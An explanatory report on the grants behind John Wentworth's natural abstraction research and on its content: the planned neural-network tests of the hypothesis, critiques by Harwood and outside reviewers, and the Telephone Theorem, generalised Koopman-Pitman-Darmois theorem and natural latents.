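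In September 2022 the LTFF awarded Wentworth $180,000 for a year of research into applications of natural abstraction. The year before, the fund had paid for tools to test the hypothesis. The new wording suggests a change of emphasis, since applying the idea only makes sense if the hypothesis is at least partly right. However, the report that lists the 2022 grant includes no assessment of what the tools had shown, and the one-line purpose may not describe Wentworth's plans well.

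FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the field, collapsed two months later, and the LTFF raised its standards as money became scarce. Bergal calculated that the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. The fund did not publish Wentworth's 2022 score, but his 2021 scores suggest that he would have passed easily.

A one-year stipend from September 2022 would have run out around September 2023, when the fund's threshold was highest. The unconfirmed $200,000 belongs to this period. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) described a few highlighted grants and referred readers to the fund's online database for the rest. Wentworth was not among the highlights. The fund accepted 19.3% of applications in those eleven months, down from 37.4% in the previous period, and its average grant was about $38,000. If the fund did give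 Wentworth $200,000, more than five times the average, while accepting so few applications, that would be the clearest sign of its confidence in him.

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the critical review *Natural Abstractions* earlier in 2023, was a guest manager at the fund in this period. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether he took part in any decision about Wentworth.

### The 2025 round

SFF recommended $258,000 for Wentworth in 2025. The six Recommenders on the main track contributed $108,000 of this and the three on the freedom track contributed $120,000, while the fairness track gave nothing. Recommenders often funded applications outside their own theme that year, so the freedom track's contribution does not mean that SFF considered natural abstraction a project about freedom. That track recommended $13.99 million in all, compared with an expected $2–4 million.

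The other $30,000 came from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that allocates money according to the unweighted average of the real evaluators' valuations. It partly offsets the S-process's usual tendency to favor projects that one person loves. About 12% of Wentworth's money came from it, close to the 10% for the round as a whole. At least one Recommender on each of two tracks also wanted to fund him, so the award did not depend entirely on one enthusiast. MIRI may still have had influence, because its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were both on the main track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not publish how individual Recommenders divided their money.

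Wentworth had already been awarded $200,000 of the $258,000 as a speculation grant, so the main round added $58,000. That grant is separate from the $200,000 in the 2023 listing. Lorell had a speculation grant of $130,000, and the main round added $100,000. James Payor, another individual researcher in the round, had been awarded $210,000 in advance. His final recommendation was $202,000, so the main round added nothing.

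The charity Lightcone Infrastructure receives the money on behalf of Wentworth and Lorell. Habryka, who wrote the case for Wentworth's first grant, runs it. The 2025 figures are recommendations, and SFF warns that some might not become grants if the arrangements prove too difficult.

### Collaborators and neighbouring projects

Eziz's grant in late 2021 paid for a nine-month apprenticeship in solving "problems-we-don't-understand". Habryka admitted that he had little information about Eziz, but he made the grant because he considered Wentworth's work some of the most promising in alignment and wanted more people to work with him. Hubinger argued similarly for funding Reber, and in both cases an established researcher's reputation helped someone the fund knew much less about. At $5,000 a month, the grant was a fairly cheap way to find out whether Wentworth could train others.

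In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Wentworth and Hubinger were two of its seven mentors at the time. The fund later made grants to several scholars who wanted to continue their research after the programme, including $24,000 to Matt MacDermott for three months of work on agent foundations. The fund's table doesn't list the scholars' mentors, so these grants can't be added to the total for Wentworth's own research.

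By 2023 Wentworth's opinion was also helping other people get grants. A team of four from SERI MATS applied for a grant to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper on a method for finding a direction in a network's activations that tracks whether a statement is true. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, doubted that this approach would contribute much to a full solution to alignment, and noted that none of the four had an established research record. Strong references from Wentworth and Colin Burns, the paper's lead author, made him much more enthusiastic. The team got $167,480.

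No other grant in the LTFF's November 2019 or May 2021 lists has a stated purpose that mentions abstraction. Several from 2022 and 2023 are close to the subject:

- Matthias Georg Mayer got $24,000 for six months of study and research on describing computational systems in a way that reveals meaningful concepts.
- Andrey Tumas got $30,000 for four months of theoretical work on making an AI system's model of the world fully interpretable.
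- Daniel Herrmann got $64,000 to spend less time teaching and more on a PhD about embedded agency.
- Three grants worth about $224,000 in total went to research on *modularity*, the extent to which a network divides into parts that work fairly independently.

The modularity work is the closest to natural-abstraction research, since a concept should be easier to find in a network if one part of the network handles it. The description of one of the three grants, $26,342 for David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi, also called modularity a subproblem of "Selection Theorems", another of Wentworth's research programmes, which is about what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. The $828,000 excludes these projects because they could inform the natural abstraction hypothesis but don't test it directly. The public lists may also omit some relevant grants, because some grantees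 chose not to have a public report.

### Lightspeed and the 2026 rounds

It is unclear whether Lightspeed funded any of this work. The LTFF reports and the 2025 SFF list do not mention Lightspeed money for Wentworth, Eziz or Lorell, but this is weak evidence because SFF published Lightspeed's awards elsewhere, alongside its own 2023 grants. Habryka ran Lightspeed and admired Wentworth's work, so an application would have had at least one sympathetic reader.

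No grant from 2026 is confirmed either, and it may be too early to expect one. SFF plans to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn and estimates that its 2026 rounds will distribute $20–40 million, according to a copy of its announcement on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. Lightcone Commons is due to make its first recommendations in October. With the LTFF closing, SFF and Lightcone Commons are the two most obvious places for Wentworth and Lorell to apply next.

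## What the researchers proposed to test in neural networks

When the LTFF funded Wentworth in April 2021, nobody could properly test the natural abstraction hypothesis, because nobody could calculate the abstractions in any system complicated enough to be interesting. The plan he published that year therefore started with a tool for calculating them. Neural networks came later, once there were calculated abstractions to compare them with.

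### The plan, step by step

1. Write an algorithm that takes a detailed simulation of a system and works out which information about one part helps to predict distant parts.
2. Run it on reasonably realistic simulations and count how many numbers the summaries need. This tests abstractability.
3. Check whether the summaries correspond to things a person would recognise, such as the separate objects in the simulation. This tests human-compatibility.
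4. Train various models on the same simulations and look inside them for the abstractions the algorithm has found. This tests convergence.
5. Look for patterns in which models learn which abstractions, try to prove theorems that explain the patterns, and run new experiments on cases the theorems don't cover.
6. Develop the algorithm into an "abstraction thermometer" that can measure the abstractions in any environment, then point it at the real world and see whether human concepts come out.

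The first step is hard because a direct calculation has to average over every possible state of everything between the two parts, and no fast general method for this is known. Even writing down the answer can be impossible. If two pieces of a wooden chair are each divided into 50 small patches, and each patch can be in 10 states, a full table of how one piece depends on the other would have 10^100 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

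Linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its neighbours plus some random noise, are much easier. Let X and Y be two distant groups of variables, each with an average of zero and normally distributed noise. The best prediction of Y from X is then

E[Y | X] = Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ X,

where Σ_XX holds the covariances among the variables in X, and Σ_YX holds the covariances between Y and X. The uncertainty around this prediction is the same whatever X turns out to be. So the number of dimensions in the summary is the rank of Σ_YX, which is the number of independent directions in which X and Y vary together.

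Wentworth tried this on a randomly wired network, using two distant regions of 110 variables each. The summary needed only 3 to 10 numbers out of a possible 110, depending on how small a contribution one ignores. When he used a different distant region, two of the three main dimensions stayed the same. This supports abstractability in a very simple world, but it doesn't test human-compatibility, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

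In the comments under the plan, Wentworth suggested a more physical experiment that someone else could take on. The experimenter would simulate some objects as collections of small elements and calculate how a tiny change in each element's starting position or momentum affects every element's final position and momentum. These numbers form a matrix J, the Jacobian. If the starting values contain small independent errors with variance σ², the final errors have a covariance of roughly σ²JJᵀ. A standard decomposition of J gives the main directions in which those errors vary. Wentworth guessed that each main direction would involve the elements of one recognisable object. This could easily be false, for example if a direction combined half of one wheel with a third of another.

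The objects couldn't be perfectly rigid, because the parts of a rigid object move together and the result would be trivial. The system also couldn't be chaotic. A volunteer built a simple version with hundreds of particles and ran it for more than 1,000 steps, but the values exploded even in an arrangement that looked stable. The volunteer suspected that the leftover jiggling of individual particles was extremely sensitive to the starting conditions, although the objects as a whole behaved predictably.

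The fourth step also needs a way to check whether a trained system has learned a given abstraction, which the plan did not specify. In his exchange with the volunteer, Wentworth suggested adding sensors and actuators to the simulation, training a controller to operate it, and checking whether the controller's internal data structures matched the main directions of J. Experimenters could then vary the sensors, the controller's design and the training method to see which controllers still matched.

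Another reader asked whether it would be enough for different systems to make the same predictions. Wentworth said no, because two systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures, and the hypothesis is about those structures. This makes convergence much harder to test, since an experimenter has to interpret each network's internals as well as score its output.

### Predictions that could fail

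The plan did not explain what would count as success or failure, as a LessWrong reviewer later complained. Another commenter pointed out that extra dimensions nearly always improve predictions a little. For example, someone who already knows the temperature and volume of a box of gas can make slightly better predictions by also checking for air currents. "Low-dimensional" is therefore a clear result only if the improvement drops off sharply after a certain number of dimensions, which is not guaranteed.

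Still, each claim implies something about networks that an experiment could contradict. The table includes discreteness, the assumption that natural abstractions are distinct from their neighbours, because Wentworth relies on it heavily.

| Claim | Prediction about networks | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | A network that predicts one part of a system from a distant part can pass all the information it needs through a narrow layer | The error stops falling once the layer has a few units | The error keeps falling until the layer is nearly as wide as the input |
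| Human-compatibility | Networks trained without human labels develop simple features that match human concepts | The most useful features pick out trees, faces or wheels | The most useful features are just as simple but cut across human categories |
| Convergence | Capable networks with different designs and goals develop matching features in the same environment | A feature from one network has a counterpart in the others, and they agree on unusual cases | Equally capable networks rely on features with no counterpart in one another |
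| Discreteness | A small change in training leaves a concept roughly where it was or replaces it with a clearly different one | Concepts from many training runs fall into separate clusters | Concepts from many training runs spread out evenly between "tree" and "tall plant" |

Abstractability is a claim about the world, so experiments on neural networks can test it only indirectly. A badly trained network might need a wide layer even if a narrow one would be enough. The tests of convergence and discreteness are more direct, because those claims are about what minds learn.

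### Two image models and the concept "tree"

Suppose a laboratory trains model A on photographs of European parks and model B on photographs of tropical cities. Both learn by filling in missing patches of each image. Neither sees any captions, which would teach both models the same English categories. After training, the researchers could test for a shared concept of a tree like this:

1. In each model, they look for a direction in the activations that separates photographs with trees from photographs without them.
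2. They look for directions that match arbitrary categories of the same size, such as "contains a tree or a bicycle, but not both". If these are just as easy to find, the search method is so flexible that finding a direction for trees means little.
3. They show both models 200 awkward photographs of bare winter trees, palms, bonsai, hedges, felled trunks and so on, and count how often the two tree directions give the same answer.
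4. They use unlabelled photographs to fit a single matrix that converts A's activations into B's, and check whether A's tree direction lands on B's. One commenter on Wentworth's plan suggested a similar translation test for autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it.

If each model classifies half of the awkward photographs as trees, two unrelated rules would agree on about 100 of them by chance. Agreement on 180 would support convergence, while agreement on only 110 would count against it, even if both models did well on ordinary photographs. Model A might be relying on green leaves and Model B on vertical trunks, in which case they would disagree about a bare oak in January.

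Some failures would not count against the hypothesis. If B's city had no trees, B could not have learned the concept there, though it should then learn it quickly from a few new photographs. It is harder to decide when a model's design excuses a failure. Other researchers had found that a common type of image classifier relies more on texture than on shape, whereas people tend to rely on shape. Wentworth pointed out that these classifiers were convolutional networks, whose design favours repeating patterns. This explanation is plausible, but the hypothesis is supposed to hold across many designs. Researchers who blame the design only after seeing a bad result can explain away almost anything, so they need to decide beforehand which designs the hypothesis covers.

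This experiment doesn't need Wentworth's tool, but it would show only whether the two models agree, not why. They might share the concept "tree" because it summarises the information that matters at a distance, or because their designs or training methods are similar. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to calculate independently which abstractions the environment contains, and the tool was meant to do that.

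### The first six months

Wentworth had planned to re-evaluate after six months. He reported the results in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an update that explains why his original approach failed and describes the theoretical work he did instead.

He started with the working method for linear systems and hoped to extend it to somewhat more complicated ones. Most smooth systems look roughly linear over a small enough region, so he planned to calculate abstractions from local approximations. Experiments on those systems would then suggest better theories, which would lead to better tools.

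This approach failed almost at once for chaotic systems. In such a system, a trajectory leaves its starting point and eventually comes back arbitrarily close to it, without ever repeating exactly. A local approximation describes how quickly nearby trajectories separate, but not how they return. Wentworth needed to know whether a system is chaotic and which information chaos will destroy over time, and a local approximation can't show either.

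He had no experiment he could run, so he went back to what the update calls "glacially slow theorizing". He looked for a compact way to represent abstractions and borrowed from statistical mechanics, which already predicts the behaviour of chaotic systems such as gases from conserved quantities like energy. The resulting theorems were attractive partly because an algorithm can look for conserved quantities by solving equations, which is often difficult but much more feasible than averaging over every state of everything in between.

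After six months, the plan stood as follows:

- The tool worked for linear systems, as it had at the start.
- Wentworth had dropped the extension through local approximations.
- He had a conjecture about the general form of abstractions, with rough arguments for it but no general proof.
- He had not yet got as far as comparing computed abstractions with human concepts, and the update reports no trained models.

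Wentworth nevertheless thought he was very close to the first big milestone, a program that takes in a simulation and outputs its natural abstractions. This was still the first step of the original plan. His next tasks were to prove or disprove the conjecture, find an efficient algorithm and test it on large simulations. A commenter on the update asked what software and how much computing power the experiments would use, and was told that the details would follow "when the time comes".

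The change of direction was reasonable. Chaos is Wentworth's main explanation of why abstractions exist, so a tool that could not handle it would have failed on the most important cases. But not all the experiments depended on the tool. Interpretability researchers were already comparing features across image networks, a subject they call *universality*. An experiment like the one with the two tree models could have gone ahead in 2021. Wentworth instead waited until he could calculate the right answer, giving up the quickest evidence on convergence for the chance of better evidence later.

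### What the 70% and the 85% refer to

Wentworth has given two probabilities that people often apply to the whole hypothesis, and he has described the claim they refer to in two different ways.

The 70% comes from *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), where he gave it as the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with "a simple embedding", or internal representation, "of human values". His largest doubt was about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, since values are a property of humans and not objects in their own right.

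At the end of 2021, another researcher cited the 70% figure in a survey of the evidence. Wentworth replied that he believed the claim had been about the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about. He described the 70% as his credence both that these things are natural abstractions and that the hypothesis is true, and said he would now put it at 85% or more. He was less certain that human values were themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

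The 85% is therefore not a simple update of the 70% as he first worded it. A network could have simple features for friends, forests and music without one for how much people value them. The 85% also can't replace the 70% in his estimate for alignment by default, because alignment by default depends on the network representing the values themselves.

If Wentworth gave at least 85% to both claims being true, he gave at least 85% to the hypothesis alone, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone. His own project had not yet reported any results from trained networks, so the increase must have come from theory, other people's experiments or a change in how he understood the claim.

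### Harwood's objection

The LTFF also helped fund one of the hypothesis's critics. Alfred Harwood wrote *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) after a conversation with Alex Altair and others on an agent foundations fellowship that the fund supported.

Harwood expects that if two systems turned out not to share their abstractions, defenders of the hypothesis would explain the failure by some difference between them, such as their senses, surroundings, memory, computing power or goals. For example, a man from an isolated island has no concept of a laptop, but nobody would count that against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all these ways, it comes close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which says that identical systems have identical abstractions.

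To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a game on a board of 36 black and white squares. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for black squares in the central 4×4 block and white squares around the edge. Both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate rule for every square. He suspects that the first agent would develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim", even though their worlds are identical.

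He is probably right about the agents, but the board is a poor test of the hypothesis. Each game begins with a random arrangement, so if every square is set independently, no square carries information about another. Then, by Wentworth's definition, there is nothing to abstract, and any groups the agents form must come from their goals. A commenter made a similar point, and added that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. The example does show that goals alone can create simple, useful concepts, so experimenters need to rule out goals as the source before crediting the environment.

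One reply to Harwood, probably from Wentworth, agrees that systems must interact with mostly the same environment to converge, but denies that they need similar senses, goals or constraints. Systems with very different senses may have to be more capable before they converge. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared, for example, but these became useful concepts as human technology improved. The reply describes a failure to converge across different goals and constraints as one of the most standard ways to falsify the hypothesis.

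This answers the charge that nothing could count against the hypothesis, but it applies only to systems whose goals and training reward fairly general abilities, and which actually acquire those abilities. A narrow or weak system may use only some of the natural abstractions. The argument is that a system reasoning without them must either use far more computation, for instance by simulating everything in full detail, or make mistakes.

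A different commenter argued that the theory rests mainly on claims about the distribution of environments, meaning which kinds of structure the world tends to contain, and that convergence between minds follows from those claims. Harwood found this confusing, because standard statements of the hypothesis explicitly include the claim that many kinds of mind will converge. He asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. The commenter answered that it would count if different AI systems failed to converge in how they represent reality, but added that the hypothesis was true under some restricted set of assumptions, and that the question was how restricted.

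That last position is hard to test because its supporters can add another restriction after every failure. Claims about environments can be tested separately, using simulations like those in Wentworth's plan, but confirming them wouldn't establish convergence. As Harwood points out, there could be one objectively best set of abstractions that many successful agents never use, just as most people get by without general relativity.

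### What can still be tested

The version in the probable Wentworth reply can be tested if researchers measure capability separately from concepts. Otherwise the argument is circular, since they could call any system with strange concepts "not capable enough". They could score each system on a wide range of tasks it was not trained for and check whether systems with higher scores have more similar features. Two systems that scored very well in the same environment but had incompatible concepts for something they both had to deal with would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. As AI improves, the hypothesis's defenders will also find it harder to dismiss counterexamples on the grounds that the systems are too weak.

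*Contrapositive Natural Abstraction*, a short proposal by another researcher influenced by Wentworth, aimed to make this relationship precise. The plan was to start with a version of the hypothesis that was too general and narrow it by proving where it fails. One goal was to find a lower limit on how similar two systems' abstractions must be, given their capabilities. Another was to find out whether much larger models always contain the abstractions of smaller ones, which would fit the idea that weak systems use a subset. The researcher later moved on to other things.

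Altair suggested to Harwood that small changes in a system's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and that only an enormously different goal would change them a lot. This would make "a wide variety of minds" measurable, but researchers would first have to agree on how to measure the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts.

Testing whether concepts are discrete may be the most distinctive test, because many theories predict that similar systems will have similar concepts. Wentworth compares discreteness to clustering points on a chart. Different methods might find two, three or six clusters and will disagree slightly about the edges, but they won't produce every possible grouping in between. Researchers could train several hundred models, gradually varying their goals or data, and plot where each one draws the line between trees and other plants. If the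 results fell into a few tight groups, they would be difficult to explain by saying that concepts simply follow goals. A smooth spread among capable models would count against Wentworth's version, even if every model had a concept close to that of a tree.

Researchers can't test the claim that *some* natural abstractions exist, because there is always another candidate to try. They would have to name the concepts before looking for them. Harwood asked defenders for such a list, and commenters offered counting numbers, "empty" and "full", and distance (though not the metre). These are good candidates for convergence, but nearly useless for telling a machine what people want. A test that mattered for alignment would need to include the concepts of people, harm and consent.

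## The theorems the funded work produced

Most of Wentworth's theorems address one of two questions: which information about a system survives over long distances, and when a variable in one mind's model of the world must be computable from the variables in another's. He worked mainly on the first question in 2021, while the LTFF was paying him to test the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell present the results on the second in *Natural Latents* (2025), where they thank both the LTFF and SFF for funding the work.

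The theorems measure information in bits. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about a variable A, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. The mutual information I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) is how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, each player whispers to the next what they think they heard, and errors accumulate. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats physical influence the same way. A toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through successive layers of air, and each layer directly affects only its neighbours. The original message M₀ and the later messages M₁, M₂ and so on form a *Markov chain*, meaning that each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

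Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player has a 1% chance of reversing it. The hundredth player has the right answer only about 57% of the time, and the mutual information with the original has fallen from one bit to about 0.013 bits. But if every player gets the number of words right, that number survives down a line of any length. More generally, the theorem implies that information that keeps leaking at later steps eventually disappears, so whatever survives must pass through those steps almost perfectly.

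1. I(M₀; Mₙ) can't rise from one step to the next, because each player knows only what they heard.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches some limit, which may be zero.
3. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing.
4. If a step loses exactly nothing, then P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. Anyone guessing the original message would make the same forecast from either whisper.

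In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang, an outside reviewer of Wentworth's work, proved the fourth step in full for variables with finitely many values. Someone who heard the earlier whisper learns nothing more about M₀ from the later one. If both carry the same amount of information about M₀, someone who heard the later whisper also learns nothing more about M₀ from the earlier one. A forecast based on both is then the same as a forecast based on either alone, so the two separate forecasts must match.

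Wentworth calls the matching quantity a *deterministic constraint*, because some function of one message always equals some function of the next. For a sealed box of gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, and the constraints are the conserved quantities, such as total energy.

The constraint may hold only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, then throws the original away. They cut two copies of each copy in the same way, and so on. No string exactly matches its parent, but each generation has twice as many strings as the last, so the average length drifts less each time. The drifts have variances of σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on, which add up to σ². Even after endless copying, the average therefore estimates the original length with a standard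 error of only σ.

### What the Telephone Theorem does not establish

The summary that survives is a whole probability distribution over the original message, and the proof doesn't limit its size. If every player repeats a million-word message perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the "summary" is all million words. The appendix to the outside review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), pointed out that Wentworth had nevertheless cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. He had also called abstractability "basically proven" while noting that the proofs didn't yet address dimension.

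Jenner and colleagues objected that the claim was specifically about dimension. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim, because examples from physics had led him to treat conserved information as low-dimensional in practice. He now thought this was arguably false in general. Abstractability may still be true of the physical world, but the evidence for it comes from examples such as gases and from his calculations on random networks, not from this theorem.

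The reviewers also thought readers would misunderstand the word "deterministic". The probability that the constraint holds exactly can be zero at every finite step, as it is with the strings. Describing surviving information as "exactly equal" in two parts of a system leaves this out.

A commenter under *The Telephone Theorem* went further and called the mathematics close to tautological. On this reading, the theorem means only that a forecast of M₀ contains everything needed to forecast M₀, and that one can't keep losing information forever. The commenter added that Wentworth wanted something more useful, such as a proof that the forecasts reduce to quantities like pressure or average length, but that the theorem gives no general way to find those quantities. This seems fair, because the proof narrows down where to look for abstractions but doesn't show that what one finds will resemble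 a concept.

It also concerns infinite distances, whereas people use concepts at finite ones. The speed of a turning gear matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so a theory that keeps only information that persists at infinite distance would discard it. Jenner and colleagues asked whether there are distinct scales at which different summaries are useful, or whether the scales blend together. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to work at finite distances and later said this had been harder than he expected.

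Wentworth had described one finite result to the reviewers. Suppose 1,000 variables carry information about a target Y, whose entropy is 10 bits. Someone removes the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed 10 bits, so at least one of the 1,000 removals must lose 0.01 bits or less. At that point, removing any other remaining variable instead would have lost no more, so the remaining variables are nearly redundant as sources of information about Y. Wentworth conjectures that interesting abstractions appear at such points, but the calculation doesn't show this.

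### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

A short summary can still correspond to a complicated distribution. An engineer who knows a gas's temperature still needs a way to describe how the molecules behave at that temperature. Wentworth hoped an old theorem in statistics would show that this description is usually simple.

Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million measurements doesn't need to keep them all. The sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares contain everything relevant, given the sample size. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. The original Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem shows that, for independent measurements from the same distribution and under some technical conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only if the distribution has the form

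P(x₁, ..., xₙ | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp(f(θ) · Σ g(xᵢ)) · Π h(xᵢ),

where θ stands for the unknown parameters and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Distributions of this form make up the *exponential family*. The parameters and the data interact only through the sum of the g(xᵢ). For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

Wentworth's generalisation drops the requirement that the measurements come from the same distribution. It also relaxes independence by letting each variable interact directly with a few others, as components on a circuit board do. If D numbers summarise all the information the system contains about θ, most of the variables must still follow the exponential form. There are fewer than k²D exceptions, where k is the largest number of variables needed to screen any one variable off from the rest. In a simple logic circuit k might be 6, so a ten-number summary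 of a million variables would allow fewer than 360 exceptions.

The proof takes logarithms, which turns a product of probabilities into a sum of many terms that each depend on only a few variables. If ten numbers are enough to calculate that sum, the terms can't vary in arbitrarily different ways. All but a few must contribute by adding to the same ten totals.

However, a summary of ten numbers, or even one, can hold any amount of data, because several numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits. For example, 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. The theorem therefore needs conditions that rule out such summaries. Jenner and colleagues wrote an almost formal statement and a proof, but said that some of these conditions still needed clarifying.

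The larger problem was linking the theorem to abstraction. Wentworth wanted to treat the information that a system repeats in many places as θ, and conclude that the low-level details follow an exponential form once that information is known. This would require the repeated information to be low-dimensional, which he hadn't proved. It would also require the details to still interact with only a few neighbours once that information is fixed, and his argument for this used another theorem whose proof turned out to be wrong. He told the reviewers he now thought there was an 80% chance the whole conclusion was false. The generalised theorem may be useful in statistics, but nobody has shown that it describes natural abstractions.

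### Mediation and redundancy

In 2022 Wentworth looked for definitions of abstraction that didn't depend on a chain of messages. In one, an experimenter repeatedly erases a variable and redraws it at random, using only what the other variables imply about it. Only information held in at least two places survives. Two copies may be too few, because if a system contains every variable exactly twice, all its information survives, however trivial. He also defined an abstraction as the smallest latent variable that makes the observed variables independent of one another. Jenner and colleagues found only informal arguments for the main claims about both definitions.

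Natural latents combine the two ideas in conditions that are easier to check. Take two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas. A latent variable L satisfies *mediation* if

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L).

Once someone knows L, learning about one chunk doesn't help them predict the other. The error in this condition is I(X₁; X₂ | L), the information the two chunks still share when L is known.

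A latent variable R satisfies *redundancy* if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that, with probability 1,

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Either chunk alone is enough to work out R. The errors are the remaining uncertainties, H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂). Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals its colour. Redundancy alone doesn't guarantee mediation, since two patches could also share information about the lighting.

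A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly a natural latent. Any one chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature well, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in another.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if L mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them, then L determines R.

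Given any value of L, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy means that both always equal R. A variable can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it never varies. If R could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, two independent copies would disagree half the time. Each value of L therefore allows only one value of R, so R is a function of L.

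The result still holds approximately when the conditions do. Let ε_med be the error in mediation, and let ε_red be the larger of the two errors in redundancy. The uncertainty about R that remains once L is known splits into two parts:

H(R | L) = I(R; X₂ | L) + H(R | L, X₂).

The last term is at most H(R | X₂), and so at most ε_red. The other term is the information R gives about X₂ beyond what L gives. Some of this can come through X₁, but no more than ε_med. The rest must come from the part of R that X₁ leaves uncertain, which is at most ε_red. Therefore

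H(R | L) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Since every mediator determines every redundant variable, a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

It follows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. They are the same variable under different labels, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. When the latents are approximately natural, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

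Relabelling can make information unreadable, though. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a function that is easy to calculate but cryptographically hard to reverse. Its input and output contain the same information, yet someone who has only the output can't recover the input in practice. If an AI system stored temperature in this scrambled form, it would count as having the same latent variable as a person, but nobody could read it. Wentworth accepted that his theory had to address how minds encode information, and in 2023 he said this was the main thing he was working on.

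### Guaranteed translation

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observables with the same probabilities but may use different latent variables in their models. Each agent's latent explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so both latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

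The "if" half follows from what came before. Bob's latent is a mediator, and a mediator determines any redundant variable, including Alice's.

The "only if" half follows from two simple models Bob could have. He could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which is a valid mediator because X₂ provides no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

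This half depends on Bob being free to memorise raw data. A real mind has limited memory, and if Alice knew that about Bob, she might get a guarantee under weaker conditions. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming that their conditions are the most general only "absent further constraints".

The guarantee covers translation in both directions only if both latents are natural. If Alice tracks only the temperature of a gas, while Bob tracks its temperature and the position of every molecule in one chunk, Bob's latent determines Alice's but not the reverse. One direction may be enough for an AI system that has to understand a human concept, provided the human concept is the natural one.

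Wentworth had a similar aim in an earlier result, *A Correspondence Theorem*, which concerns when part of today's theory must have a counterpart in any better theory that replaces it. He found that the theorem applied exactly where a model makes deterministic predictions about how observables are related. Redundancy is a condition of this kind, because it requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always to be equal. Wentworth and Lorell return to the same problem and suggest that scientists could make their concepts more likely to outlast a theory by choosing natural latents.

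### Two batches of coin flips

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias exactly mediates between the batches and ε_med = 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. Carol can compute it from the first batch and usually guess it from the second, since a coin that landed mostly heads in one batch will probably do so in the other.

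The exceptions are coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The chance of this is about 6%, and the median is then uncertain by up to one bit, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

According to the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This guarantee is meaningful, because the median has one bit of entropy, but it is also conservative. Wentworth and Lorell leave the proof of a tighter bound, 0.058 bits, as an exercise. The tighter bound holds because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts. A direct calculation gives a true error of about 0.04 bits.

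This example illustrates a mediator and a redundant variable, but neither of them is a natural latent. Rough calculations for several candidates show how hard it is to satisfy both conditions at once:

| Candidate latent | Error in mediation | Largest error in redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 bits | 0 |
| The median of the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits |
| The number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 6.1 bits |
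| The exact bias | 0 | Unlimited |

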